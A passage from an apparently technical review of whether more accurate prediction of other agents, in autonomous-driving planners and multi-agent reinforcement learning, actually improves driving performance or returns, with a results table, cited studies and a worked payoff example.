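| Perfect prediction | 0 | 0 | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| MTR | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini (86% fewer parameters) | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| Extrapolating current motion | 2.23 | 1.52 | 0.697 | 0.748 |

With the simple planner, extrapolating each road user's current motion did as well as MTR and better than Wayformer, the most accurate predictor. That planner collided in 12% of scenes even with perfect predictions. With the planner that prepares several plans, learned predictors clearly beat extrapolation, but their ranking by driving performance did not match their ranking by accuracy. With 50 scenes, differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may be due to chance. All three learned predictors also had errors more than 50% higher in the simulated drives than on the recordings, another case of state-distribution shift.

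Bouzidi and colleagues found that the simple planner suffered more from predictions that changed abruptly over time, because it kept changing its plan. Average error does not measure these abrupt changes. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) also found a substantial gap between accuracy on fixed recordings and driving performance, with two other planners. Accuracy is still informative in some comparisons. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites Waymo research in which lower prediction loss went with fewer driving failures as models of one design got more data and computation. The relationship did not hold between different designs.

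In *Integrating Agent Modelling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Santosh (2024) tested prediction among agents that were all learning at once. An added network summarised each agent's observations in a vector and learned to predict how often the other agents took each action. In the simpler games, including foraging and covering landmarks, returns with the network were equal or lower. In a StarCraft battle with three types of unit, they were slightly higher and varied less. Training took 21 to 27% longer with the network.

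During training, the network's predictions of the other agents' actions got worse while returns went up. Santosh takes this as a sign that the summary is useful even when the predictions are inaccurate. But returns normally rise as agents learn, and the other agents' policies were changing, which makes them harder to predict. The comparison with agents that had no network is better evidence, and agents with the network did little better than those without it.

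### When better prediction should raise returns

In Uther and Veloso's payoff example, the opponent plays A, B and C with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. An agent that knows only these frequencies plays move 1 every time and averages 332.5. An agent that knew the opponent's move in advance would answer A and C with move 1 and B with move 2, and average 422.5. Prediction can therefore add at most 90 points on average in this state.

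The ceiling is zero if move 1 is the better reply to all three of the opponent's moves, because the opponent's action then does not affect the agent's choice. This was nearly the case on Petran and Edelkamp's dense map, where losing one piece of food made little difference.

The opponent's move must also be predictable. If the opponent draws its move at random with those frequencies on every visit, the best possible forecast is 20%, 30% and 50%, and the agent can gain none of the 90 points. If the move depends on something the agent can observe or infer, such as a destination, the agent can gain some of them, but only if it uses the predicted probabilities properly when choosing its own move. The simple driving planner and the untrained Qwen2.5-7B did not do this.

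If a network already sees everything the opponent responds to, it can learn good replies directly from reward, and an explicit prediction may only speed up learning, as in Höpner's version of Stag Hunt. Petran and Edelkamp saw a similar effect when they gave both the baseline and the agent with the heatmap a map of where the food and the opponent probably were. With long vision on the sparse map, the lead from the heatmap shrank from 0.96 pieces of food to 0.04, partly because the baseline improved and partly because the agent with the heatmap got worse. With short vision, a lead of 0.6 remained.

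Modelling opponents can help more when they vary, because one fixed reply suits opponents that all behave alike. In tests by Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues, the gaps between methods generally grew as the opponents became more diverse. In predator-prey with limited vision, a method that predicts future states did worse than no opponent model when the opponents were least varied.

Before building a predictor, researchers can test whether one could help by giving the agent the opponent's true action probabilities, as Höpner did. If returns do not improve, a learned model whose predictions are given to the agent in the same way is unlikely to help. If returns do improve, the gain is roughly the most that a predictor of the next action can add, and researchers can weigh it against the extra training time.
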